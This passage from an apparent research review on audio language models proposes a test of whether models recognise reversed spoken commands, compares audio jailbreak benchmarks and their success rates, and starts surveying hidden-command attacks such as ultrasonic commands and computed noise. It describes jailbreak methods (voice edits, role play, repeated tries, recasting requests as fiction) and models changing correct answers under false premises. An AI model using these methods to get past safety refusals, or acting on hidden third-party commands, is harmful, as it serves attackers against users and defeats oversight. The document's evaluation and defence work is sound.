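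A system could transcribe every unclear clip in both directions, without first detecting signs that it was reversed. It would then have to choose between the two transcripts. This might be easy for a reversed command, since "turn on the kitchen light" is a more likely thing to say than most of the false transcripts a recogniser produces. But favouring likely sentences could also lead the system to accept a false command from a recording that contained none.

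*Audio-Mind* warns that a tool's output can mislead a system that treats it as evidence for more than it supports. A transcript of the reversed file is good evidence of the words in the recording, but no evidence that the user wanted the light on. An assistant that routinely reverses, cleans up and retries unclear audio would find commands that nobody in the room could have understood.

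## How to test whether a model recognises a disguised command

A convincing test has to distinguish recognising a command from guessing it, inventing it or reversing the file with a tool. The experiment proposed below would do this using only harmless household commands, such as "turn on the kitchen light". Nobody appears to have run it, although researchers have tried many of its parts separately on other sounds, on text or on people.

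### Recordings and controls

The tester would write 200 short commands and make ten versions of each.

| Version | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Forward command | The model can't do the task even with plain speech |
| Forward nonsense words | The model reports a command whenever it hears a voice |
| Whole reversal | (The main test) |
| Local reversal in segments of 25, 50, 100 and 200 ms | The model fails on any edited recording, however small the change |
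| Reversed nonsense words | The model reacts to the sound of reversed speech, not to the words |
| Noise with the same length, loudness and mix of frequencies | The model gives the same answers without a voice |
| Silence of the same length | The model answers from the prompt alone |

The nonsense words need to follow the sound patterns of English, and the speaker should say them with the rhythm and melody of the real command. Several sounds in each word should change. Changing only one consonant per word, as Ishida and colleagues did in Japanese, is not enough, because a model that decodes "kitten light" or "kiffen light" might reasonably report "kitchen light".

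Half of the commands should be familiar and half should be unlikely, such as "turn the piano lamp green at noon", because a model can guess a familiar command from a fragment. All the recordings should be new and unpublished, so that no model has been trained on them.

The tester would use several speakers, both synthetic and human. Published results conflict on whether the type of voice matters. Nesterenko and colleagues found that a cascade answered far more unanswerable questions when the voice was human. Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing is Believing?*, had three people record 100 arithmetic problems and reached the same conclusions as with a synthetic voice. Neither study reversed the speech.

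The tester should also use at least two languages and measure speaking speed, since speed explained much of the difference between languages in Ueda and colleagues' tests.

### A measure for each stage

A detection test would ask the model a yes-or-no question, "Does this recording contain a spoken command?" Reversed nonsense makes this hard because it also contains a voice. A separate question, "Is someone speaking?", would test whether the model can tell reversed speech from noise, which it could do without recognising any words.

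For transcription, the model would write down the words, and the tester would calculate the word error rate. This rate can be misleading because short commands resemble one another. A model that writes "turn on the bedroom light" for every recording has an error rate of only 20% on "turn on the kitchen light", because four of the five words match. The tester should also score each transcript against the other 199 commands. If the transcripts match their own commands no better than the others, the model has not recognised the commands. The tester should count blank transcripts and refusals separately.

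In the test of understanding, the model would choose between four commands, such as turning on the kitchen light, the kitchen fan, the bedroom light or the bedroom fan. A guess would be right 25% of the time. These options also make mistakes informative, because a model that recognises only "kitchen" will split its answers between the two kitchen commands.

The 25% baseline applies only if the wording of the questions and options doesn't hint at the answer. *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation* (López, Kesiraju and Luque, 2025) reports that the best of the text-only models scored 48.3% on the MMAU benchmark when given the questions and options without any audio. Random choice would have scored 25.7%. The right baseline is therefore the model's own score on the same questions with silence in place of the audio.

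López and colleagues also found that audio models' multiple-choice scores depended on the wording and order of the options, which shouldn't matter. Rewording only the wrong options made Audio Flamingo 2's score on MMAU range from 27.1% to 63.0%. Kimi-Audio averaged 63.8% across all 24 orders of the options, but its answer was right in all 24 for only 33% of the questions.

Four orders of the answer options would be enough for the proposed test, with the right answer in each position once. A model that always picks the first option would score 25%, and one that guesses at random would get all four right for 0.4% of commands. The options should also be about equally long, because López and colleagues suspect that models tend to pick longer ones.

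To test whether the model acts on a disguised command, researchers would give it control of a simulated home, where software logs every instruction the model sends but there are no real devices. The user would ask the model in writing to carry out any command in the recording. Without that request, a model that doesn't act on a command may have recognised it and rightly ignored it.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes a way to score decisions about when to act, in which acting when one should is a hit and acting when one should not is a false alarm. In the simulated home, switching on the right light after a reversed command would be a hit, and switching on anything after reversed nonsense would be a false alarm. The tester should separately count how often the model switches on the wrong device and how often it asks for confirmation.

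### Correcting for a tendency to say yes

Suppose a model says "command present" for 70% of the reversed commands. That sounds impressive, but the same model says it for 40% of the reversed nonsense. Signal detection theory splits such results into sensitivity, which is how well the model tells the two kinds of recording apart, and a criterion, which is how much evidence it needs before it says yes:

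$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

H is the hit rate, 0.70, and F is the false-alarm rate, 0.40. The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Since z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.40) is −0.253, the sensitivity d′ is 0.524 + 0.253, or about 0.78. The criterion c is −0.14, which indicates a slight bias towards answering yes.

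With equal numbers of commands and nonsense clips, this model would be right 65% of the time. If the tester played 200 of each, the 95% confidence interval for d′ would be roughly 0.5 to 1.0. The model can tell commands from nonsense better than chance, but much less well than a reader might assume from the 70% figure.

d′ cannot be calculated when a model's hit rate is 1, because z(1) is infinite, so researchers usually adjust such rates to slightly below 1. If every model has a perfect hit rate, however, their d′ scores differ only because of false alarms. This happened in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), where every model correctly identified all the word pairs it had generated itself. The same could easily happen with forward commands. Those scores would confirm that the test works, but they would not be a good way to rank models.

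The formula also assumes that the evidence varies equally for commands and nonsense. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three fairly small language models on factual questions in text, and this assumption failed in all 42 conditions. When it fails, d′ can change when only the criterion changes. A tester can reduce the problem by collecting the model's probability of answering "yes" instead of just the answer. Counting hits and false alarms at many cut-offs gives a curve, and the area under it measures sensitivity without the assumption.

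Testers should also keep the temperature fixed. It controls how randomly a model chooses words, and Cacioli expected it to change only the criterion. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 also increased the area under the curve, even though the models gave fewer correct answers, with accuracy falling from 59.2% to 33.6% in one case. Comparing one model at a low temperature with another at a high one could therefore produce a difference in "sensitivity" that has nothing to do with hearing.

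### What happens when the prompt suggests an answer

Vokey and Read's students heard messages in reversed records once someone had told them what to listen for. A model whose prompt says "there is a hidden message in this recording" may also report one, perhaps because it treats that statement as fact.

The best evidence comes from Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, who asked five audio models 4,319 questions about recordings. They first asked each question plainly. In one test, they then asked it again with an answer built into the request, which began "Analyze the provided audio about", followed by that answer. They inserted a wrong answer if the model had been right the first time, and the right answer if it had been wrong.

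| Model | MMAU: right answers that changed after a false premise | Spoken arithmetic: right answers that changed after a false premise | MMAU: wrong answers that became right after a true premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 65.6% | 42.4% | 56.4% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 47.9% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.0% | 3.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 53.9% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.1% | 2.2% | 75.4% |

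Three of the models almost never changed a correct answer in response to a false premise about arithmetic, where the speech was clear and they could work out the answer. On the more varied sounds of MMAU, the same models changed about half of their correct answers. The table counts any change, including changes to a wrong answer other than the suggested one. However, in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and question set that the researchers checked, including some from a related test, more than 60% of the changes were to the suggested answer.

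The last column matters just as much for reversed commands. A true hint can turn a wrong answer into a right one without the model hearing any better. If a tester tells a model that a reversed recording is about a kitchen light, the answer "kitchen light" is little evidence that the model recognised the command.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) asked ten models questions with false premises about recordings, such as how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. Gemini 3.7 Flash made unsupported claims in 9.5% of its answers about speech, 62.6% about other sounds and 73.6% about music. The researchers suggest that words make a false premise easier to check. If so, a model may resist suggestion much less when speech is reversed, because it has no clear words to check the premise against. Nobody has tested this prediction.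 The benchmark's figures may be slightly too high because it relied on written descriptions of the clips, which can leave out real sounds.

Noever and McKee found a contrary result with an ambiguous clip that people could hear as either of two words. People who had been given one of the words as a cue consistently heard that word, while an AI system tended to stick to one interpretation. But this result comes from a single clip, and most of the systems in the study were speech recognisers, which don't follow instructions as a chat model does.

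The proposed test would compare three kinds of prompt:

- A neutral prompt would not mention hidden or reversed speech.
- A true hint would state that the recording contains a command played backwards.
- A false hint would use the same sentence with reversed nonsense or noise, or would name the wrong topic, such as a timer when the command is about a light.

Suppose that with a neutral prompt, a model reports a command in 30% of reversed commands and 10% of reversed nonsense. With the hint, the figures rise to 70% and 40%, as in the earlier example. The model's ability to tell commands from nonsense has barely changed, with d′ moving from 0.76 to 0.78. Almost all of the change is in the criterion, which has dropped from 0.90 to −0.14, meaning that the model is much readier to report a command whether or not there is one. A tester who used only real commands would see the rise from 30% to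 70% and probably conclude that the hint had helped the model recognise them.

Language models seem to behave roughly this way with text. In *Represented but misread* (2026), attempts to bias models' judgements of texts mainly moved the criterion and left sensitivity about the same. Rephrasing a statement about how common each answer was nearly halved its effect on one version of Gemma 3, so the tester should write each hint in several ways.

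Testers should also give any hints in writing. When Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues presented both the question and a misleading remark as audio, three models changed an average of 41.5% of their correct answers, compared with 18.5% when only the question was spoken. A hint in the recording itself can also have a large effect. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) added a voice repeating a wrong answer to recordings of animals, and Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell from about 75% to about 25%.

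These comparisons are needed even if the prompt warns the model not to be misled. In *Hearing is Believing?*, such warnings helped moderately in several tests, but false premises in the request still changed many answers.

The scoring also has to allow for answers like "I can't tell". Soi and colleagues had people re-mark 1,000 responses from each of two earlier benchmarks, and found that the original scorers had greatly overstated hallucination, partly because they marked down models that admitted uncertainty. For a wholly reversed recording, "I can't make out the words" may be the best answer a model can give. Scorers should count it as a failure to recognise the command, but not as a hallucination.

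### Code tools and human listeners

The tester would test each model twice, once without tools and once with the ability to run code, and would save the code to check whether the model had reversed the file. Commercial assistants may use tools without showing them, so the tester can rule out tool use only by running the model directly.

People would hear the same recordings and answer the same questions as the models, but would skip the simulated home. Each person should hear each command in only one version, because someone who has heard "turn on the kitchen light" forwards has a good chance of recognising it backwards. With 200 commands and ten versions, listeners could be split into ten groups. Each group would hear a different 20 commands in each version, and no two groups would hear the same command in the same version. For the models, starting a new conversation for each recording prevents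 the same problem.

Noever and McKee's nine volunteers took 7.3 minutes on average to work through 23 audio puzzles. At that speed, 200 recordings would take just over an hour, so the test would probably need two sessions. Nine people would be too few, because their scores ranged from 30% to 83% and the 95% confidence interval for their average ran from 40% to 64%. Lepori and Firestone's experiments are a better example to follow, as each had 100 participants and showed the answer options only after the clip.

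The panel's results would determine which versions can be called "disguised". A version would count as hidden from people only if listeners failed to transcribe it and did no better than chance on the four-way choice. Some listeners should also hear a few recordings without any warning, as a bystander would.

### How many trials, and what counts as one

Suppose a model recognises none of the 200 reversed commands. Its true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

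$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$$

So the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, someone who tried 100 different commands would have a 78% chance of at least one success. When no trials succeed, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials.

Repeating the same recording doesn't provide those trials. In Nesterenko and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-Audio's ten answers to an unanswerable question nearly always got the same verdict. If a tester plays 20 commands ten times each and the ten answers always agree, the experiment effectively has 20 trials, and the upper limit is 14%, not 1.5%. According to *evalci* (2026), a description of software for comparing models, allowing for repeated sampling of the same question can more than triple the margin of error.

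*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, together with all their paraphrases. The proposed test would similarly draw commands at random, with replacement, and keep every voice, version and repeat of a command together.

Using the same commands in every version also makes real differences easier to detect. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar approach, comparing two models on the same questions. Suppose a model recognises 76 of the 200 commands when the reversed segments are 100 milliseconds long, and 60 when they are 200 milliseconds. With two unrelated sets of commands, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 9% of the time, so the tester couldn't conclude much from it.

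But suppose the tester compares the results command by command and finds that 20 were recognisable only with the shorter segments and four only with the longer ones. The other 176 had the same result both times, so they give no evidence about which length is harder. If segment length made no difference, the 24 that changed should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would happen less than 0.2% of the time. The totals are the same as before, but the evidence is far stronger because comparing each command with itself removes the differences between easy and hard commands.

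*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes two checks on the test itself that would help here. A null test compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. A positive control uses a case where the researchers know that an effect exists. For reversed commands, a good positive control is a system that reverses every file before transcribing it. It should score about as well on fully reversed commands as an ordinary recogniser does on forward speech. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the recordings or the scoring.

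### Looking inside the model

A model that fails these tests may not have extracted the words from the sound, or it may have extracted them but not used them. Tests of the model's internals can help tell these cases apart.

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* used linear probes to test whether the right answer could be read from different stages of a video model. For some kinds of question, a probe could read the answer from the vision encoder's output, but its accuracy fell to chance in the late layers of the language model. This suggests that the model had the information and something else overrode it. For other kinds, the probe was near chance at every stage, which suggests that the information never got into the model's representations in a usable form.

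The same approach should work for sound. The tester would train a linear probe to tell reversed "kitchen" from reversed "bedroom", first from the audio encoder's output and then from successive layers of the language model. The probe would be trained on some speakers and sentences and tested on others. A second probe, trained on the same activations with the labels shuffled, would show how well a probe can do by memorising. A linear probe could still miss words that the encoder stores in a more complicated form, so failure at every stage is weaker evidence than success.

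Even if a probe finds the word, the model may not be using it. A tester can check this with activation swapping, which Primus and Widmer used to study the order of sounds. The swap would be between two reversed commands that differ in a single word. If putting the "bedroom" activations into the "kitchen" run changes the answer to "bedroom", the model is using the word it decoded.

The prompt needs to be identical in both runs so that only the sound differs. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* used this control and found that Qwen3-Omni's answer was fixed before the last fifth of its layers, so audio swaps after that point would be too late to change it.

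Activation swapping can help to explain a model's success but not a complete failure, because Primus and Widmer's formula divides by the difference between the model's normal answers to the two recordings. If a model gives the same answer to reversed "kitchen" and reversed "bedroom", that difference is zero and the measure is undefined.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, can test whether the model simply lacks practice. Results with text are encouraging. The models trained on reversed text by Yu and colleagues and in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* handled it well, though neither study involved sound.

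The proposed experiment would train one copy of an audio model on reversed recordings paired with normal transcripts, then test it on new speakers and new sentences. For comparison, a second copy would get the same amount of extra training on forward speech. A third would train on recordings in which noise completely drowns out the words. If the third copy also improves on the four-way choice, it has learned which commands are likely, and some of the gain from reversed speech may have the same cause.

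If training on reversed speech greatly improved the model's performance on new reversed sentences, that would show that the information was available and the model had lacked training. Failure would be harder to interpret, because reversing a whole recording doesn't destroy the information in it, but the model's encoder might discard it. The tester could train the model twice, once changing only the language model and once changing the encoder as well. If only the second works, the original encoder was probably the obstacle.

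### What each result would mean

| Result | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| The model does badly on forward commands | The test or the model has a more basic problem, and the other results say nothing about reversal |
| It says "command present" equally often for reversed commands and reversed nonsense | It cannot tell them apart, however often it says yes |
| It tells reversed speech from noise, but scores no better on the four-way choice than with silence | It detects a voice but recognises no words |
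| It beats its silence score on the four-way choice, but its transcripts are poor | It recognises some words or sounds |
| It transcribes new reversed commands, familiar and unlikely, with a neutral prompt and no tools | It recognises reversed speech |
| It succeeds only with familiar commands | It is probably completing a guess from fragments |
| A hint raises reports of commands equally for real commands and nonsense | The hint changed its willingness to say yes, not its hearing |
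| It succeeds only when it can run code | It can find and undo the reversal, but it does not recognise reversed speech directly |
| It switches on the right device but reports no words | It recognised more than it reported, provided that it rarely acts on nonsense |
| Performance falls steadily as the reversed segments get longer | It tolerates small changes in timing, which is different from decoding whole reversal |
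| A probe finds the words in the encoder, but they fade in later layers | The model extracts the words and then fails to use them |
| Training on reversed speech brings large gains on new speakers and sentences, and the control training does not | The model lacked training, not information |
| It recognises none of 200 independent commands | Its success rate in these conditions is probably below 1.5%, but not necessarily zero |
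| It recognises commands that the human panel cannot | The disguise could hide a command from people while the model still understands it |
| Neither the model nor the panel recognises the commands | The disguise hides the words from both, so it is of little use for giving the model commands |

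## Safety benchmarks: does changing how a request sounds change the answer?

Researchers have tested audio language models on altered speech mostly to see whether the models stay safe. They take a request that a model should refuse, such as one for help with fraud, and change the speed, pitch, accent or emotion of the voice, or add background noise. A person could still make out the words, so a model that refuses the plain version should also refuse the altered one. Researchers call an attempt to get past a model's refusals a jailbreak.

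*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 models on spoken and written versions of 246 harmful requests. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) contains 20 edited versions of each of 4,700 requests. The safety part of *AudioTrust* (Li and colleagues) has 600 requests in emotional voices. Feng and colleagues review this work in their May 2026 survey and add their own test of ten open models.

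| Study | Requests | Models | What the researchers altered | Judge of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 246 | 12 | Accent, voice, language, speed, pitch, loudness, background sound | GPT-4o, with a human check of 180 replies |
| Cheng and colleagues | 4,700 | 9 | Accent, emotion, speed, pitch, intonation, loudness, noise | Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe |
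| Li and colleagues | 600 | 14 | Emotion | GPT-4o and Qwen3, with human review |
| Feng and colleagues | 100 | 10 | Accent, emotion, age, gender, language, speed, pitch, noise, echo | A language model |

None of these alterations reverses the whole recording. *AudioTrust* also has hallucination tests that put events in an impossible order, such as an engine starting before the ignition, but they don't play the recording backwards. The review by Feng and colleagues lists signal processing such as echo, compression, pitch, speed and background music, but not reversal. There is now plenty of evidence on speed, pitch, accent, emotion and noise, but none in these sources on reversed requests.

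### One alteration at a time

Cheng and colleagues report results for each edit separately, so their study is the clearest test of what a single edit does. GPT-4o's audio model answered 0.7% of openly harmful requests when the recordings were unedited, and no edit raised that rate by more than 1.5 percentage points.

SALMONN, an open model, was far less stable. Its 13-billion-parameter version answered 31.3% of the plain recordings, 59.9% of those with added machine noise, 48.1% of those slowed down and 8.4% of those sped up.

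For Qwen2-Audio, nearly every edit lowered the attack success rate. Adding background voices, for instance, lowered it from 16.8% to 9.1%. For SpeechGPT, another open model, one change of pitch lowered the rate from 14.1% to 0.5%. Cheng and colleagues call both models resilient because the edits rarely made them less safe. But the pitch change altered SpeechGPT's behaviour on almost all the requests it had previously answered. Either the higher voice made the model more likely to refuse, or it could no longer understand the request.

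Cheng and colleagues also examined the internal representations of three of the models. Just after the audio encoder, recordings with the same edit clustered together in all three. In the later layers of Qwen2-Audio, the edited recordings moved close to the originals, while in the smaller version of SALMONN they stayed apart through the last layer. Perhaps SALMONN learned to refuse harmful requests in ordinary speech, but its representations of noisy speech fall outside what that training covered. That would explain the results, but the evidence is limited to plots of three models, and nobody altered the representations to see whether the answers changed.

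Ordinary differences between voices mattered less. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the average success rate across the 12 models stayed between 21.5% and 24.5% for male and female voices, three accents, three other speech synthesisers and six human speakers. Individual models varied more. SALMONN answered 38.6% of the requests in an American accent and 19.1% in a British one. Spirit LM's rate rose from 27.2% to about 40% with each of the three non-American accents. With 246 requests, the margin of error for one model is about five points, so these differences are probably real.

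Changing the language made a bigger difference. The average fell to 18.9% in Chinese and 6.5% in Russian, which Peng and colleagues attribute to a lack of non-English training data. Qwen2-Audio's figure, however, rose from 7.3% in English to 27.2% in Portuguese.

The evidence on emotion is less clear, because Li and colleagues' main results give refusal rates for requests in angry or sad voices but do not compare them with neutral readings of the same requests. The commercial models refused at least 97.6% of requests in every category, as judged by GPT-4o. Feng and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment that did vary the emotion, in which moderate emotion got past the models' safeguards more often than other strengths.

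### What happens when an attacker can keep trying

Success rates are much higher when researchers try many versions of a request and count a success if any of them works. Cheng and colleagues made 32 versions of each of 262 requests by combining edits. Success rose from 13.3% to 48.8% for Qwen2-Audio, although most single edits had made that model answer less often. It rose from 31.6% to 85.1% for the smaller SALMONN, and from 0.7% to 8.4% (22 requests) for GPT-4o's audio model.

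Peng and colleagues allowed 600 versions of each request, and reached success rates of 65.4% for GPT-4o's audio model and 97.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even a small chance of success on each try can produce rates this high, because a request with a 0.2% chance gets through at least once in 600 tries about 70% of the time.

Some of the increase would probably happen without altering the speech. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (2025), Yang, Qu and colleagues put 350 harmful questions to five models, five times each with identical wording. When Qwen-Audio, the predecessor of Qwen2-Audio, received the questions in writing, 7.5% of its replies were harmful, but 19.7% of the questions got at least one harmful reply. A fair test of altered speech would therefore compare 32 altered versions with 32 tries at the plain recording, with the model's usual randomness left on.

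Feng and colleagues' results have the same limitation. Their ten models answered 7.1% of plain spoken requests on average. With 20 tries, changing the manner of speaking raised this to 45.8%, and processing the recording raised it to 22.3%. Some changes to the manner of speaking also translated the request, so the words were not always the same.

Wording mattered at least as much as sound. When Feng and colleagues recast the requests as fiction, 37.6% succeeded on a single try. This took about 12 seconds per request, compared with 75 seconds for the 20 ways of speaking. The highest average success rate in *JALMBench*, 96.2%, also came from rewording. Peng and colleagues class this attack as audio, but in the version they used, a language model repeatedly rewrote the request and a synthetic voice read out the result.

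### The same attacks in writing and in speech

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *AudioJailbreak* that written jailbreaks often stop working when a synthetic voice reads them out. Text attacks succeeded 42.7% of the time on text models, but only 9.1% of the time on end-to-end audio models. They remained effective against cascaded systems. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, since a cascade turns the attack back into text.

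This comparison changes several things at once. The text models and the audio models are different systems, and a cascade with a good recogniser may simply understand the speech better. Peng and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they gave each model the same attacks in both forms. Here are five of their models on two well-known text attacks, one based on role play and one on nested stories:

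| Model | Role play, written | Role play, spoken | Nested stories, written | Nested stories, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 83.3% | 8.5% | 68.3% | 1.6% |
| SpeechGPT | 69.9% | 1.2% | 73.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 27.6% | 26.0% | 62.2% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4o's audio model | 0.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.2% | 72.4% | 15.0% | 31.7% |

Attacks on SALMONN and SpeechGPT nearly always failed in speech, but speech made attacks on both commercial models more successful. The weaker models' inability to follow a long, complicated spoken prompt is a more likely explanation than protection from end-to-end processing, since Gemini was much easier to attack in speech. Peng and colleagues similarly link lower attack success rates in speech for SpeechGPT and Spirit LM to the models' poor general performance on audio. The other seven models gave mixed results.

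Length is part of the problem, because a text attack may take minutes to read aloud and Qwen2-Audio, for example, processes only 30 seconds of audio. As Peng and colleagues made one attack longer, its average success in speech fell from 30.9% to 18.9% and then 10.6%. The longest version averaged 330 seconds. The researchers attribute its poor results largely to recordings that exceeded the models' limits. Some models may therefore never have received the harmful part.

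Plain requests, without a jailbreak, are short enough to avoid this problem. On average, they succeeded 17.0% of the time in writing and 21.5% in speech, but the models differed widely. LLaMA-Omni answered 9.6% of the written requests and 58.9% of the spoken ones, so its text safety training had not carried over to speech. Qwen2-Audio answered 6.9% of the written requests and 7.3% of the spoken ones.

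Yang and colleagues found a much larger gap for Qwen2-Audio. Over five tries, it gave a harmful answer to 28.5% of the questions when they were written and 56.7% when they were spoken. For single replies, the rates were 10.9% and 28.1%, so the repeated tries do not explain the difference from *JALMBench*. The two studies used different questions and judges, and Yang and colleagues sent a written instruction with their recordings. Whether Qwen2-Audio treats speech and text alike seems to depend on the test.

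### Refusing or failing to understand

A model that misunderstands a harmful request usually gives a harmless answer, which the benchmarks count as a failed attack. A model can therefore appear safer because it recognises speech less accurately.

When Yang and colleagues gave SALMONN written questions, the smaller version gave harmful answers to 32.8% of them, compared with 68.2% for the text model it was built on. They attribute the lower rate to the large amount of irrelevant text SALMONN produced, not to better safety. The opening words of its replies support this explanation. Qwen2-Audio's harmless replies were mostly explicit refusals that began with phrases like "I'm sorry", while SALMONN's replies began in much the same way whether they were harmful or not. SALMONN was apparently trying to answer everything, but its answers were often irrelevant.

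Li and colleagues similarly warn that, in *AudioTrust*, open models often randomly fail to recognise the audio, which may inflate their safety scores. Peng and colleagues wanted to screen the incoming speech for harmful content, but a basic speech recogniser could not accurately transcribe some of the edited recordings, so they screened only the replies. People may be able to understand those recordings, but some models may not.

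A transcription check would separate the two explanations. Let u be the share of recordings that a model understands, and assume that it never gives a harmful answer to a request it has not understood. Then

$$\text{overall success} = u \times \text{success on the recordings it understood}$$

In Chen and colleagues' comparison, 42.7% of attacks succeeded against the text models and 9.1% against the audio models. Poor comprehension could explain this whole gap if the audio models understood only 21% of the recordings. Even if they were as easy to jailbreak as the text models when they understood an attack, their overall success rate would be 42.7% of 21%, or about 9%. If a check showed that they understood 90% of the recordings, the success rate on those would be about 10%, and poor comprehension could explain very little of the gap.

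To check whether a model understood the recordings, a tester would play each one again in a new conversation and ask only for the words. Some models might refuse to transcribe a harmful request, so the tester should also use harmless requests of the same length, with the same voice and edits. If a model answers the harmless requests in a noisy recording but refuses the harmful ones, it is refusing because of their content. If it gets both wrong, its low attack success rate is not evidence of safety. A poor transcript doesn't prove that the model failed to understand, though, because a model can identify a request without recognising every word.

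Reversing the whole request would be the extreme case of this problem, because a model that could not make out a single word would refuse nothing and still get a perfect safety score.

### The effect of irrelevant sound

Audio can affect a model's safety even when the request is written, so misheard speech can't explain every change in its answers. Yang and colleagues gave four open models harmful questions as text, along with a recording of silence or random noise. They report that adding the recording changed the attack success rate by up to 32.58%.

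The 32.58% figure is for one model, Qwen-Audio, and a question counted as harmful if any of five replies was harmful. The figure appears to mean percentage points. Adding 32.58 points to the starting rate of 19.7% with no audio gives about 52%, which fits the scale of the paper's chart, while a relative increase of 32.58% would give only 26%. The figure is also the largest of 21 results for that model, from three kinds of sound at seven lengths, and the largest of many results usually overstates the typical effect. For the smaller SALMONN, the chart spans only a few points.

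Still, an increase from 20% to 52% is too big to dismiss. The written question stayed the same and the model had no speech to misunderstand, so adding audio alone made it less likely to refuse. Random noise affected all four models, while silence mainly affected the two Qwen models. Yang and colleagues also found that the extra audio shifted the models' internal representations of the question, which may have made it less similar to the examples they had learned to refuse.

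Six of the 12 models in *JALMBench* require some audio, so Peng and colleagues sent them a second of silence with each written request. If silence changes how readily those models refuse, their scores for written requests partly reflect the silence, which complicates comparisons between speech and text.

The finding gives another reason to include noise and silence as controls in tests of disguised speech. Without them, a tester might attribute a change to a hidden command when any sound would have caused it. The finding is not evidence that models detect commands in noise.

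### How far to trust the scores

The language models that judge the replies vary in quality. Peng and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o, with people on 180 replies. Its verdicts closely matched the human verdicts, with only three replies wrongly labelled harmful, and two other language models mostly gave the same verdicts. In *AudioTrust*, the two judges' scores sometimes differed widely. Step-Audio2 resisted 69.0% of requests about illegal activities according to GPT-4o and 99.6% according to Qwen3. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.8% with one judge and 82.6% with the other on attacks set in a business context.

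Li and colleagues report that people agreed with their automated scoring more than 97% of the time. If both judges had agreed with people that often on the Step-Audio2 replies, their totals would differ by at most six points, but they differ by 30. At least one judge must have been much less reliable on those replies. Definitions of success also vary. Cheng and colleagues counted harmful replies of 50 words or fewer as safe, even when they gave useful answers to harmful questions.

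Synthetic voices seem to be a smaller problem, at least for plain requests. Six people recorded all of Peng and colleagues' requests, and their recordings had an average success rate of 21.5%, almost the same as the synthetic voices. But Peng and colleagues used synthetic speech for their edited recordings, as did Cheng and colleagues, and a person shouting over traffic sounds different from a clean synthetic voice with traffic noise added. Feng and colleagues did not test natural accents, microphone recordings or playback through loudspeakers.

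The models tested also become outdated quickly. Yang and colleagues' best performer, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave harmful answers to only 1.8% of spoken questions, yet an attack they designed for speech succeeded 70.7% of the time. Both results are now out of date, as are Peng and colleagues' results for a December 2024 preview of GPT-4o's audio model. Feng and colleagues' results are more recent but cover only open models. They warn that commercial systems may have additional safeguards and behave differently, so their figures don't show how the voice assistants people use today would perform.

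## Instructions that people nearby do not notice: laboratory and field evidence

Unlike in a jailbreak test, where the user is the attacker, a hidden instruction comes from a third party while the user is present. It therefore has to change what the model does without making the user suspicious. Researchers have found several quite different ways to attempt this.

### Noise, ultrasound and computed sounds

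In 2016, Carlini and colleagues produced garbled commands that a speech recogniser could transcribe but people could not, although Lepori and Firestone later found the gap smaller than it had seemed. Early hidden commands also often required detailed knowledge of a particular recogniser, but Abdullah and colleagues produced theirs without it in 2019.

Ultrasonic commands, which became known through the 2017 DolphinAttack study, exploit the microphone instead. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, trace these attacks to the way microphones distort sound. People can't hear frequencies above about 20,000 hertz, but a microphone that picks them up can distort them so that the command reappears at ordinary speech frequencies. The recogniser then receives something close to plain speech, so it needs no special ability to decode the command. A later attack, NUIT, used frequencies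 near the top of the human hearing range. The University of Texas at San Antonio reports that it worked on the voice interfaces of popular products and that an online video playing on a laptop or phone could deliver it.

Computed perturbations exploit the model itself. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner published a well-known method for changing a recording so that people barely notice the difference but a speech recogniser outputs a sentence of the attacker's choice. In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues applied the idea to models that follow instructions. According to Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, that work consisted of a few demonstrations on two models, and people could hear the changes.

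### A sound that contains no spoken command

To create a perturbation, an attacker starts with the text they want the model to produce and searches for a sound that leads that particular model to produce it. Unlike a reversed recording of a command, the sound need not contain the command's words in any form, and filtering, slowing down or reversing it would not turn it into a recording of someone saying the command.

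In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) computed noises two or four seconds long and gave them to Qwen2-Audio with no speech to decode and no written prompt. In all 12 conditions they tested, the model wrote the attacker's sentence word for word in ten tries out of ten.

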